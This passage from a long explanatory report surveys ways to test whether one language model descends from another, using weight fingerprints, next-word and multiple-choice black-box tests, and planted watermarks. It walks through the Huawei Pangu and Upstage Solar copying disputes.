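which is roughly how many directions matter. If 64 singular values are equal, f is 64; if one of them dwarfs the rest, f is close to 1. They then split the model into eight blocks from bottom to top and average f within each. A model of any depth becomes a list of eight numbers, and the similarity of two models is the squared correlation between their lists.

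On a first set of 29 pairs, this worked perfectly. Related models scored at least 0.91, even after pruning or quantization, and unrelated ones at most 0.23. It did worse on a larger set of 30 related and 90 unrelated pairs, where a threshold of 0.9 missed three related pairs (10%) and wrongly flagged four unrelated ones (4.4%). With false alarms limited to at most 1%, He and colleagues detected 83% of the related pairs using 64 singular values, but only 43% using 128.

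An error rate of 4.4% may be acceptable for checking one suspect against one likely parent, but it is far too high for a search. If an investigator compared a suspect with the roughly 45,000 repositories that account for nearly all of Hugging Face's downloads, about 2,000 unrelated models would match. The fingerprint takes little compute, so an investigator could sensibly use it to narrow the candidates, then run a test like that of Zhu and colleagues on the models that remain.

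The fingerprint is also easier to attack. He et al. changed the gate tables of a Qwen model by at most 3% of their overall size, in the directions that matter most. This lowered the model's similarity to its parent to 0.891, just under the threshold, and made it about 3% worse at predicting text. Random changes of similar size had almost no effect, so an owner is unlikely to hide a model's origin this way by accident.

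*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) uses a simpler profile, the overall size of each weight table from layer to layer. Pairs of models that shared a base scored at least 0.997 for similarity. Models of different sizes in one series, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, never scored above 0.930, and models from different developers averaged 0.31. The gap between 0.930 and 0.997 is wide, but the comparison included only 20 shared-base pairs, not counting copies with added noise.

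They also measure how far the main directions in each table have turned, which indicates how much a child has changed. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.976 against its original after training on a tenth of a small instruction dataset, and 0.889 after training on all of it. Alibaba's own reasoning version of Qwen3-4B scored 0.184 against the original Qwen3-4B. A regulator could use such a measure to judge how heavily a company has modified a model, but a low score is not evidence against descent.

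### Which model came first?

The distance from A to B is the same as the distance from B to A, so none of these similarity scores can show which model is the parent and which is the child. *Witness Overlap* gets around this by using a third model from the same family, called the witness.

Children of one parent usually move away from it in unrelated directions, because their makers trained them on different things. From the parent, the child and the witness therefore lie in different directions, while from the child, the parent and the witness lie in roughly the same direction. The method measures the overlap between the two directions from each candidate and identifies the one with the lower overlap as the parent.

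Suppose that training changed the child's weights by u and the witness's by v. Let ρ be the cosine similarity between u and v, and let λ be the size of u divided by the size of v. The overlap seen from the parent is simply

ρ.

From the child, the parent lies in the direction −u and the witness in the direction v − u. The cosine similarity between those two is

(λ − ρ) / √(λ² + 1 − 2λρ).

This is larger than ρ, and the rule gives the right answer, whenever ρ is below λ/2.

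If the child and the witness moved equally far from their parent in nearly unrelated directions, with λ = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the overlap is 0.10 from the parent and 0.9/√1.8, or 0.67, from the child. The rule picks the parent by a wide margin. But if the child moved only a tenth as far as the witness, so that λ = 0.1 while ρ stays at 0.1, the overlap from the child is (0.1 − 0.1)/√0.99, or 0. This is lower than the parent's 0.10, so the rule wrongly picks the child. It fails because a lightly tuned child is so close to its parent that the distant witness lies in almost the same direction from both.

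Such cases appear to be rare. *Witness Overlap* tested the rule on 176 language models in 16 families, each with one base model and its descendants. The average overlap was 0.023 from the parents and 0.553 from the children. With one witness at a time, the rule was right in 1,469 of 1,542 decisions (95.3%), counting each pair once for every available witness. Averaging the scores of all the witnesses gave the right direction for 99.4% of the pairs. Nearly half of the 73 single-witness errors came from SmolLM2-135M, a family of very small models.

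Two earlier methods did worse on the same models. Yu and Wang's Neural Phylogeny has a rule that the model with the smaller weights overall is the parent, which was right 76.9% of the time. The comparison left out the method's trained version. MoTHer, by Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, links models with similar weights into a tree, then uses the number of extreme weights to decide which model in each linked pair is the parent. This rule was right 74.4% of the time. Each method found the base model in only three of the 16 families, whereas *Witness Overlap* found it in 15 or 16, depending on how it measured overlap.

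The correct answers came from the hub's metadata and model descriptions, the same declarations that such a test is supposed to check. This circularity matters less for the direction of descent, because a maker who names the famous base model instead of the real parent still gets the direction right. But the test can't show how well the method separates parents from grandparents, and it covers only makers who were willing to declare a parent. *Witness Overlap* makes no claim about models that somebody has tampered with.

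The rule can fail in families with more than two generations. Suppose the witness is the child's child, and that each round of training moved the weights equally far in unrelated directions. Then ρ and λ are both about 0.71. The overlap is about 0.71 when measured from the true parent and 0 when measured from the child, so the rule wrongly identifies the child as the parent. The rule finds the point where the family branches, which in a family of two generations is the base model. In IBM's Granite 3.1 family, most of the recorded descendants come through two fine-tunes of the base, and the method might well misidentify one of those as the root. Most of the test families consisted of a base and its direct descendants, so this weakness would barely have affected the results.

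If the tester knows the base, the same measurements can put a chain of fine-tuned models in order. *Witness Overlap* fine-tuned five base models three times in succession and recovered the order of all five chains. The method is less accurate at telling whether two related models are parent and child or siblings. For language models, its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on the two kinds of pair) was 82.4%. A large family tree built this way would contain many wrong links, so an investigator should treat the links as leads to check.

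### The accusation against Huawei

On 30 June 2025, Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a "mixture-of-experts" model, whose layers contain many small networks, only a few of which run for each token. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI published *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), which accused Huawei of having built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The paper alleged that Huawei had "upcycled" the Qwen model by converting its ordinary layers into groups of experts and then continuing the training.

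Each layer of a language model has four tables of attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. Yoon and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of each table, which gives four curves per model, running from the first layer to the last. They then correlated Pangu's curves with Qwen's. The four correlations ranged from 0.867 to 0.973 and averaged 0.927, whereas most pairs among the 12 models they compared fell between 0.3 and 0.7.

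Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reported the company's reply the next day. Huawei's lab said it had developed and trained the model independently and that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models".

Twelve models are too few to establish what is normal. Chen and colleagues later made the same kind of comparison for 27 pairs of models from different developers, and five pairs scored higher than Pangu and Qwen. The highest score, 0.956, was for Llama-2-7B and a model from DeepSeek. Llama-2-7B and the larger Llama-2-13B, which Meta released as separate base models, scored 0.984. One likely reason for these high scores is that the statistic compares curves with only a few dozen points. If the weights in two models both spread out gradually towards the last layers, the curves will correlate strongly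 regardless of the models' origins.

The two groups' figures are hard to reconcile. Both compared Qwen2.5-7B with Llama-3.1-8B. Chen and colleagues report 0.916 for that pair, while Yoon and colleagues say that even closely related models rarely exceeded 0.8. The groups probably calculated the average differently, in which case Pangu's 0.927 isn't directly comparable with the later scores. To find out how unusual the match is, somebody would have to run the same program on Pangu, Qwen and many unrelated models.

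Yoon and colleagues checked some known descendants, including a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had openly upcycled from one of its own models. That model's curves still resembled its parent's, so an upcycled model can keep the pattern. But an accusation also needs evidence that models trained from scratch don't have it.

The accusers had another clue in Huawei's published code, which contained the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group" (Zhang, 2025). In its statement, quoted in Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, Huawei said it had referred to other open-source code in line with the relevant standards. Copied code is consistent with copied weights, but developers often reuse published code to run a model they trained themselves.

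This exchange did not settle the matter. The analysis disappeared from GitHub, the code-sharing site where HonestAGI had posted it, though The Decoder noted that an archived copy remained. The robust test of Zhu and colleagues would support a verdict much better, because it allows for changes of architecture and compares thousands of individual units.

### The disputes in South Korea

South Korea's government has been running a contest among five teams to build a national AI model without depending on foreign ones. One team, led by the company Upstage, entered a model called Solar Open 100B. On 1 January 2026, shortly before the first evaluation, Ko Suk-hyun, head of the start-up Sionic AI, claimed that this model was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by China's Zhipu AI.

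His evidence was the cosine similarity between the two models' LayerNorm weights. These are multipliers that rescale the numbers passing through a layer, and each model has 4,096 of them at every point where LayerNorm is applied. KoreaTechDesk reported a similarity of 96.8%, while Sionic AI's own later account gives 0.99.

LayerNorm weights are a bad choice for this comparison. They all start at 1 and mostly stay positive, so any two lists of them point in much the same direction. If the weights in both models average m and vary around that average by a standard deviation of s, without any relation between the two, the expected cosine similarity is about

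m² / (m² + s²).

With m = 1 and s = 0.1, this is 0.99. Testing whether two models have the same pattern requires first subtracting each list's average, which turns the cosine similarity into an ordinary correlation.

Sionic AI did this itself and published the result. Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* adds two comparisons that the accusation had lacked. One is with INTELLECT-3, a declared fine-tune of GLM-4.5-Air, and the other is with Phi-3.5-MoE, an unrelated model from Microsoft. These are the scores for the layer where each pair looked most alike:

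| Pair | Relationship | Cosine similarity | Correlation after subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 | parent and child | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Solar and GLM | disputed | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and Solar | unrelated | 0.99 | about 0.02 |
| Phi and GLM | unrelated | 0.99 | about 0.02 |

Sionic AI also compared every layer of Solar with every layer of GLM. The average cosine similarity was 0.950 for layers in the same position and 0.940 for layers in different positions. If Solar were a copy of GLM, layers in the same position would have been clearly more similar than the others.

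Over 90% of INTELLECT-3's LayerNorm weights in the first few layers had changed during training, yet their correlation with the parent's weights was still close to 1. The match therefore did not arise merely because INTELLECT-3's makers had frozen these weights.

This correction removed the statistical case against Upstage. Sionic AI acknowledges that it doesn't prove Upstage trained the model from scratch, because LayerNorm weights make up less than 0.0002% of the model. A copy of GLM with its 4,096 channels consistently reordered would also show a correlation near zero. Still, Upstage was accused of ordinary fine-tuning, and the one confirmed fine-tune in the comparison looks completely different from Upstage's model. Upstage also held a public verification meeting in Seoul.

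Part of the dispute concerned code, as in Huawei's case. According to Digital Today, Upstage said it had used parts of an open-source Hugging Face codebase to make Solar easier to run. Upstage said the licence allowed this and that it had since corrected the attribution.

Other teams in the contest faced similar questions. Huxiu's *中国模型，全球底座* (2026), a Chinese article on foreign use of Chinese models, says that at least three of the five teams had used Chinese open-source models in some way. It counts among them the team led by Naver, South Korea's largest internet company, and describes that team's image and audio encoders as similar to those of Alibaba's Qwen. The article gives no measure of the similarity and no comparison with an unrelated encoder, so this claim can't be assessed the way the one about Solar can.

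A team could train its own language model and still attach someone else's encoder, which a comparison of the language layers would miss. If the team left the encoder's weights unchanged, the numbers in the two files would be identical, so no statistical test would be needed. If it trained the encoder further, an investigator should test the encoder separately, as Zhu and colleagues did with StripedHyena. The contest's rules would determine whether a model with a borrowed encoder counts as a national model.

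Many disputes about a model's descent end without any test of the weights. In March 2026, the Japanese company Rakuten presented Rakuten AI 3.0 as a leading domestic model. Huxiu reports that developers found the entry "deepseek_v3" in its configuration file within hours, and Rakuten then added a notice crediting DeepSeek. In September, the Saudi company HUMAIN announced a "100% Saudi Model" with exactly the same size as MiniMax M3, a Chinese model. After users pointed this out, the man who had announced it confirmed that HUMAIN had built it on MiniMax's model.

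Both cases depended on an admission. A configuration file describes a model's architecture, which anyone can copy and train from random weights. Huxiu also lists India's Sarvam AI because its model uses the same type of attention and the same reinforcement learning method as DeepSeek's, though Sarvam says it trained the model from scratch. DeepSeek has published both techniques, so Sarvam's model would share them whether the company had borrowed DeepSeek's weights or only read its papers. Comparing the weights could show which it did.

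## Can descent be detected without seeing the weights?

A fine-tuned model's answers usually resemble its parent's, and a tester can measure the resemblance without seeing either model's weights. If the tester can submit raw text and read the next word the model produces, the best-studied test finds roughly nine in ten descendants with few false alarms. The test does much worse on a finished chat service.

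Companies that sell access to a model usually keep its weights on their own servers. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) describes a model owner who audits such a service with only black-box access, without knowing the model's training history or its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions). A regulator without the power to demand the weights is in the same position.

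Licensors have good reason to run such checks. In *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) recount how a team released Llama3-V in 2024 without crediting MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, the model it came from. The team admitted this after public scrutiny and withdrew the model. If the team had only sold access to Llama3-V, MiniCPM's developers could have examined only its answers.

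Those answers are informative because many sentences have no single right continuation. After "Scholars carefully examined the fragile", one model may add "manuscript" and another "document", depending on chance details of their training. Fine-tuning a model to handle customer complaints is unlikely to change that choice, so the fine-tuned model tends to produce the same word as its base model.

### Comparing the next word

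Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test. Besides the suspect and its suspected parent, the test needs control models, which have similar abilities but are not the suspect's ancestors. It has five steps:

1. Collect prompts of five to twenty words that break off in mid-sentence. Avoid phrases like "To be or not to", which nearly every model would complete in the same way.
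2. Give every prompt to every model and record the first token of each reply. If a service picks randomly among likely tokens, repeat the prompt and take the most frequent one.
3. Calculate μ, the share of prompts on which the suspect and the suspected parent give the same token. Calculate the same share for the suspect and each control.
4. Test whether μ is significantly higher than each control's share.
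5. Adjust for the number of comparisons, and report descent only if the suspected parent beats every control.

For step 4, the usual formula is

z = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2m(1 − m)/T),

where μᵢ is the control's share, m is the average of the two shares and T is the number of prompts. Suppose the suspect agrees with its suspected parent on 55% of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 52%. Then z is 1.34 and the p-value is 0.09, which is inconclusive. With 3,000 prompts and the same shares, z is 2.33 and the p-value is 0.01.

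Step 5 is necessary because ten independent comparisons, each with a 5% risk of error, would produce at least one false success about 40% of the time. The Holm-Bonferroni method sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on, up to the largest with 0.05. In the example, the closest control has the largest p-value, 0.01, which is low enough if the other nine pass.

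This procedure limits the risk of mistaking a chance difference in agreement for a real one, but it can't show that descent caused the difference. Two models may also agree because their developers trained them on similar data, and Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge that only experiments can measure how often this leads to a wrong result.

They ran the test on two collections of models from Hugging Face. The first had 10 base models with one to four billion weights and 100 of their fine-tunes. The second had 57 smaller base models, 383 descendants and some unrelated models. The tester had to pick the parent from all the base models. In the table, precision is the share of reported parents that were correct, and recall is the share of real descendants whose parent the test found.

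| Prompts per model | Precision, larger models | Recall, larger models | Precision, smaller models | Recall, smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

Using more prompts identifies more descendants but also wrongly flags more models that aren't descendants, because a larger sample can detect slight similarities that have nothing to do with descent. Two sizes of GPT-2, which count as separate base models, agreed on 64% of prompts, compared with an average of 33% for pairs of base models in the second collection. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also found that independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a real parent and child.

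The choice of controls therefore matters a great deal. When Nikolić and colleagues used only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones. A programming model will agree more with any other programming model than with a general chatbot, so an accuser who uses only chatbots as controls will wrongly conclude that one programming model descends from another.

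Precision rose to nearly 100% when the tester named one suspected parent in advance. But each false pair in that experiment was a child and a randomly chosen wrong parent. Real accusations usually concern models that already look alike, so they are harder to judge.

### One suspect or a whole hub

*Witness Overlap* repeated this test on its own 176 language models. The test detected 146 of 160 true pairs of base model and descendant, a recall of 91.25%. Among 2,400 unrelated pairs it gave one false alarm, so its precision was 146/147, or 99.32%.

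That precision depends on how common true pairs were in the experiment, where they made up one in 16. Suppose a regulator searches a hub of two million models for the descendants of one base model, and there are 1,000 of them. At the same rates, the search gives

true descendants found: 1,000 × 0.9125 ≈ 910

false alarms: 1,999,000 / 2,400 ≈ 830.

Nearly half of the flagged models would be innocent, even though the test is exactly as good as before.

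The figure of 830 is very uncertain because it comes from a single false alarm. If the 2,400 comparisons were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate would run from about 1 in 95,000 to 1 in 430, or about 20 to 4,600 false alarms on this hub. The real uncertainty is greater. The 2,400 pairs appear to be 160 descendants, each compared with the 15 base models of the other families, so one unusual model could affect many pairs. Sixteen well-known families are also a poor sample of everything on a hub.

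The share of flagged models that are real descendants depends as much on the size of the family as on the error rate. If the base model had 100,000 descendants on the same hub, the search would find about 91,000 of them with about 800 false alarms, so 99% of the flagged models would be real descendants. A search for the descendants of Qwen, which has over 150,000 on record, could therefore work well, but the same search for an obscure model would flag mostly unrelated models.

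A positive result is much more conclusive when a particular model is already under suspicion. Suppose leaked documents or a suspicious configuration file have put the probability of descent at 50%. A positive result is about 2,200 times as likely for a descendant as for an unrelated model, so it would raise that probability to over 99.9%, or to 99.7% at the pessimistic end of the confidence interval. A negative result would lower it only to about 8%, because the test misses some real descendants. These figures assume that the suspect resembles the models in the experiment and that nobody has tried to disguise it.

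So a regulator can reasonably use the output test to investigate a particular service, but should treat the results of a hub-wide sweep as leads to check by comparing the flagged models' weights. Starting with the weights may be cheaper, because testing two million models with 3,000 prompts each would take six billion responses.

### Prompts designed for one base model

Random prompts waste many queries on words that unrelated models would also choose. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces LLMPrint, a method that designs prompts for each base model. It picks two words and searches for a string of text that makes the base model slightly more likely to begin its reply with one than the other. Because this preference is slight, an unrelated model is unlikely to share it consistently. The search also makes all other words improbable, so that fine-tuning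 is less likely to change the preference. The tester repeats this for about 300 word pairs, counts how many preferences the suspect shares, and compares the total with the scores of known unrelated models. Hu and colleagues tested five base models against 463 fine-tuned or otherwise further-trained suspects and 230 quantized ones. Depending on the base model and the type of suspect, LLMPrint detected 88–97% of descendants with grey-box access and 81–98% with black-box access. The false-alarm rate never exceeded 1.5%.

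A black-box tester who sees only text has to ask each question about 100 times to estimate which word the suspect model is most likely to give, which takes 30,000 queries in all. If the service also reveals token probabilities, 300 queries are enough. Probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens are nearly as useful as probabilities for all of them.

### What a service puts in the way

A chat service wraps the user's words in a chat template, a fixed format that marks where the user's message ends and the reply begins. A model given half a sentence without the template continues it, but with the template it may reply that the sentence seems incomplete. The first word of that reply shows little about the model's ancestry.

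*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) measured the loss of accuracy using AUC, the probability that a related pair scores higher than an unrelated one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Nikolić and colleagues' test scored 0.988 when every model received raw text, but only 0.556 when each model received its recommended format. With the recommended formats, it found 19% of related pairs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. LLMPrint's AUC was 0.516 under the same conditions, far below what its developers' results suggest.

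Stemma, their own method, uses 40 multiple-choice questions that the base model confidently gets wrong, whatever the order of the options, and that an unrelated model doesn't get wrong in the same way. Shared mistakes are better evidence of descent than shared correct answers, because unrelated models can also agree by both being right. In one example, a fine-tune of Qwen2.5-7B gave its parent's answer to 39 of the 40 questions, while an unrelated Qwen model did so for only 10.

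Stemma found 87.8% of related pairs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. In a second experiment, which varied system prompts, role-play instructions, document retrieval and the randomness of replies, it found 93.5%. It needs only 160 queries (40 questions, each asked in four orders). A 1% false-alarm rate would still produce about 20,000 false alarms on a hub of two million models. Zhang and colleagues warn against making an accusation based on a score alone.

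Other comparisons also show black-box tests performing poorly when queries are limited. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Lines*, allowed each method 200 queries per model on a benchmark of 149 models, including merged and distilled ones. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the black-box methods found 23–37% of related pairs, while a method with access to the models' internals found 63%. They attribute this to each layer of a model compressing information about its weights, so less of it reaches the output. *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (2026) reports perfect separation for descendants of Qwen2.5-7B with a newer black-box method, but low scores for several older ones. In all three comparisons, the researchers were presenting their own method, so an independent trial would be more convincing.

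A provider may also filter out strange prompts. LLMPrint's optimized strings can look like attacks, and one filter that Hu and colleagues tried blocked 19% of them. With the remaining prompts, LLMPrint still detected 92% of the fine-tuned descendants of Llama-3-8B, compared with 94% without the filter. Keeping the prompts secret matters more, because a provider who knew the exact prompts and word pairs could train the model to reverse its preferences and escape detection completely. Stemma's questions come from a public exam set, so a provider could train against those too.

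Rate limits slow some tests much more than others. A limit of a few hundred queries a day would barely delay Stemma but would stretch LLMPrint's black-box test over months. Nikolić and colleagues reduced their test from 3,000 prompts to 500 by choosing prompts on which the known models disagreed, and its accuracy stayed similar.

Routing is harder to deal with, because a service may send some questions to one model and the rest to another. *KBF* (2026), a paper on auditing such services, cites research on gateways that substitute or mix models. If a service sends half its traffic to a descendant of base model A and half to a descendant of base model B, its answers will agree about equally with A and B. If B is among the controls, A won't match the answers better than B does, so the next-word test will miss the descent from A. A tester could look for groups of answers that follow different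 patterns, but would need many more queries.

Heavy later training weakens all these signals. The descendants of Mistral-7B that LLMPrint missed had dropped about 20% in their scores on standard ability tests, which suggests that further training had damaged them. A provider has little reason to sell a damaged model, so the more worrying case is a model like Cursor's Composer 2, which changed a great deal and improved. Experiments on ordinary fine-tunes are a poor guide to whether a black-box test would recognize it.

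### What probabilities add

A tester who can see the probabilities a suspect model assigns to text can use a stronger test, if the base model's developer recorded the order of its training data. Models retain recent training text slightly better than older text, so Kuditipudi and colleagues measure whether the suspect assigns higher probabilities to passages that came later in the base model's training. If the developer shuffled the data, an unrelated model would show this pattern only by chance, even if it was trained on the same passages. The test therefore has an exact false-alarm rate, unlike the tests based on similar answers.

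The method was tested on more than 40 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo, two families whose training data are public. The p-value was at most about 1 in 100 million in all but six cases. A variant needs only a few hundred tokens of the suspect's writing, so it could test whether a social media account runs on a particular model. But the tester must first repeat the last part of the base model's training several times with the data in different orders. For most commercial models, only the developer has the necessary records.

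Probabilities can also help to show who descends from whom. TRACE-Edge, the method presented in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, uses the fact that fine-tuning on a task raises the probability a model gives to that task's training examples. Its children inherit much of the increase. For each possible parent and child, the method measures the change δ in average log-probability on every task, then calculates

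score = δ₁ − max(δ₂, |δₘᵢₙ|),

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the largest and second-largest changes and δₘᵢₙ is the lowest.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model on mathematics, then fine-tunes the result on translation. From the mathematics model to the translation model, only translation improves, say by 0.5, so the score is 0.5. From the base model to the translation model, translation improves by 0.5 and mathematics by 0.4, so the score is only 0.1. From the translation model to the mathematics model, translation falls by 0.5, so the score is −0.5. TRACE-Edge computes this score for every pair and finds the tree with the highest total score.

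On 25 small trees that the researchers built, TRACE-Edge identified the right parent 74% of the time when the tester had the actual fine-tuning examples, compared with about 17% for guessing and 62% for a tree based on next-word agreement. With similar examples that the models had not trained on, TRACE-Edge's accuracy fell to 56% overall, and to 23% for the trees that started from Llama-3.1-8B. A related method, TRACE-Set, identifies which tasks each model has learned, then looks for a parent with one task fewer. Its accuracy was 84% with the actual examples and 50% without them.

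Both methods assume that the tester knows the base model and all the fine-tuning tasks, no model is missing from the tree, and nobody has merged any models. These conditions rarely hold on a public hub. They might hold when a company pays a contractor to fine-tune a model, since the company may have supplied the training data itself and its contract can require access to the probabilities.

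## Can a developer mark a base model so that its descendants carry the mark?

A developer can plant a mark in a base model before releasing it, and most lightly altered descendants will carry it. The mark usually survives quantization and pruning, but it fades when someone retrains all the weights or merges the model with an unmarked one. Its main advantage over a fingerprint that arises from ordinary training is that the developer can choose a mark with a known, very low false alarm rate.

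The mark has to be in the weights. A company that runs its own chat service can mark text as the model generates it by slightly steering the choice of words, but people who download a model run it with their own software and can leave that step out.

### Three kinds of mark

One kind of mark is a statistical pattern in the weights. A secret key determines which weights the developer changes and in which direction, and each change is too small to noticeably affect the model's behaviour. A tester usually needs the suspect model's weights to read the mark.

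A developer can also train the model to give a planned reply to a secret prompt, such as a string of unrelated words that nobody would type by accident. The tester needs only black-box access, so this works on a chat service. But a developer who uses the prompt in a public dispute reveals it, and the provider can then block it. In *LineageMark*, Zhang, Xu and Zhu (2026) cite a version of this method designed to survive merging, but they point out that marks based on behaviour don't let a series of contributors each add their own.

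The remaining kind of mark is a bias in the text the model generates. In the most common scheme, a secret key re-sorts the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens after each token, and the model favors green ones. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, 200 tokens of unmarked text should contain about 50 green ones, with a standard deviation of about six. A text with 90 would be very strong evidence of the mark. The tester needs the key and some text, but no access to the model.

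### How GaussMark works

Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari (2025), in *GaussMark*, add a pattern to the weights and read it from the text. Their method has four steps:

1. Draw a random number for every weight in one layer, from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a small standard deviation σ. This list of numbers, ξ, is the secret key.
2. Add each number to its weight and release the result. Keep the original weights.
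3. To test a text, run it through the original model. For each weight in the layer, calculate gᵢ, the rate at which the text's log-probability would rise if that weight increased.
4. Calculate the score

ψ = Σ ξᵢgᵢ / (σ √(Σ gᵢ²)).

The marked model tends to write text that the key's changes make more likely. In such text, ξᵢ and gᵢ often have the same sign, so the score is high. For example, suppose the layer has only three weights, σ is 0.01, the key is (0.01, −0.02, 0.005) and the text gives g = (3, −4, 0). The sum is 0.03 + 0.08 = 0.11, the square root is 5, and the score is 0.11/(0.01 × 5) = 2.2.

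If the text is independent of the key, the score follows a standard normal distribution exactly. It exceeds 2.33 in about one test in 100, and exceeds 6 in about one in a billion. This is true whether a person or another model wrote the text, because the randomness comes from the key. Block and colleagues prove this with almost no assumptions about the model.

Such a guarantee would make searching a whole hub much easier. In a search of two million models, GaussMark with a threshold of 6 would produce an expected 0.002 false alarms, against roughly 830 for the next-word comparison. But the guarantee doesn't cover misses, and Block and colleagues can predict how often the test will detect marked text only under simplifying assumptions. Detection is harder when the text is short or when the model has little choice of words.

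### How well marks survive

In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025), Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues marked Llama-2-7B in several ways, altered the marked models and had each one generate 100 texts of 200 tokens. The table gives the share of texts in which they detected the mark at a 5% false-alarm rate. The green-token model had learned its bias by being trained to imitate a marked version of itself.

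| Change to the marked model | GaussMark | Green-token bias |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Quantization to 8 bits | 96–99% | 99% |
| Quantization to 4 bits | 95–97% | 98–99% |
| Pruning of 20% of weights | 98% | 99–100% |
| Pruning of 50% of weights | 91–97% | 98–100% |
| Merge, 30% unmarked original | 82% | 82% |
| Merge, 50% unmarked original | 68% | 50% |
| Merge, 70% unmarked original | 33% | 17% |
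| Merge, 90% unmarked original | 10% | 4% |
| Adapter trained on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 96% | 99% |
| Full fine-tuning on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 66% | 55% |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 48% | 35% |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 29% | 22% |

With only 100 texts per setting, these figures could be off by up to ten percentage points. The lowest figures are close to the 5% that an unmarked model would give.

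Quantization and pruning do little damage to the mark because they are designed to preserve the model's behavior, which includes the mark. Merging the marked model with the unmarked original dilutes the mark. Fine-tuning on general web text does the most harm, probably because the researchers tested for the mark in the same kind of text. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the mark was weaker in mathematical text than elsewhere. Testers should therefore look for the mark on topics outside the fine-tuning data, for example by asking a medical model about football.

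A text mark can also identify a model more reliably than the table suggests, since a tester can usually collect many texts from the same suspect. A detection rate of 29% corresponds to an average GaussMark score of about 1.1. If the tester treated 25 such texts as one long text, and their gradients were largely unrelated, the score would average about 5.5. Chance alone produces a score that high about once in 50 million tests. The guarantee would still apply, because it covers texts of any length. Gloaguen and colleagues scored each text separately, so it is an open question how much pooling helps in practice.

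Newer marks last longer in some respects. Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, build a green-token bias into the last layer of the model, which converts its internal state into a score for each token. They marked Llama-2-7B and then trained it to follow instructions. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, they detected the mark in every news-style text but in 70% of replies to instructions. The corresponding detection rates were 78% and 30% for GaussMark, and 95% and 9% for the older green-token method.

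OpenStamp's detector compares the probabilities that the marked and unmarked models assign to a text. The typical result for unmarked text depends on its source, so the detector has no guaranteed false-alarm rate. A threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human news articles might wrongly flag a larger share of another model's writing. OpenStamp is therefore weaker evidence for an accusation than GaussMark, even though it detects more marked text.

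The developer must also keep the unmarked weights private, since anyone with both versions could work out the mark. Bakshi and colleagues conclude that their method can't be used on models whose unmarked weights are already public. The thousands of existing descendants of Llama 2 or Qwen2.5 will therefore never carry such a mark.

Merging is a common way to lose a mark by accident. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, count more than 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face. To help the mark survive, they simulate merging while training the model to carry it. At each step, they temporarily mix the model with its unmarked original in random proportions and adjust the weights so that the mixture also shows the bias.

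They tried this training on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with two other kinds of text bias. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it raised detection after an equal merge with the unmarked original from about 7% to 88% for one and from about 2% to 87% for the other. Detection of GaussMark, which had no such training, fell from 89% to 34% after the same kind of merge.

In practice, people more often merge two fine-tunes of the same marked model. Such a merge can weaken the mark even though it keeps the root's full contribution. Scharff and colleagues merged a mathematics fine-tune and a German fine-tune in equal parts. They detected an ordinary green-token mark in 8% of the merged model's mathematical texts, compared with 21% and 25% for the two parents. With merge training, the figure was 53%.

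The extra training took about 48 GPU-hours, compared with 16 for the ordinary mark, which is very little computing for a company that trains base models. The loss of quality may matter more. The model's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 85.0% to 81.9%, though most of the drop came from the mark itself, since the model with the ordinary mark scored 82.5%. Merge training also gave little protection against fine-tuning. After the German fine-tuning, detection in English text was about 34% with merge training and 35% without it.

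Training the mark in with more data may help it survive fine-tuning. In a small experiment with GPT-2, Gloaguen and colleagues used about nine billion tokens to train in the mark instead of 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics, they detected it in 91–96% of texts instead of 66%. The gain was smaller on web text, from 73% to 79–84%.

All these experiments concern people who weren't trying to remove the mark. Someone willing to spend enough effort can remove any of the marks described here. Casper and colleagues similarly say that people can undo any safeguard in an open model with enough retraining, so designers can only hope to make this laborious. A mark is therefore good at catching careless copying, but its absence doesn't show that a model has a separate origin.

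### Why a mark names the root and not the branch

Everyone who downloads an open model gets the same file with the same mark. Finding that mark in a suspect model shows that the suspect descends from the base, but not which of perhaps a million downloads it came from or how many other developers changed the model along the way.

A planted mark adds less when the tester has the weights, because the tests of Zhu and colleagues can already show that two models are related without using one. It is more useful if different copies carry different marks, because a mark can then identify a particular contributor or recipient.

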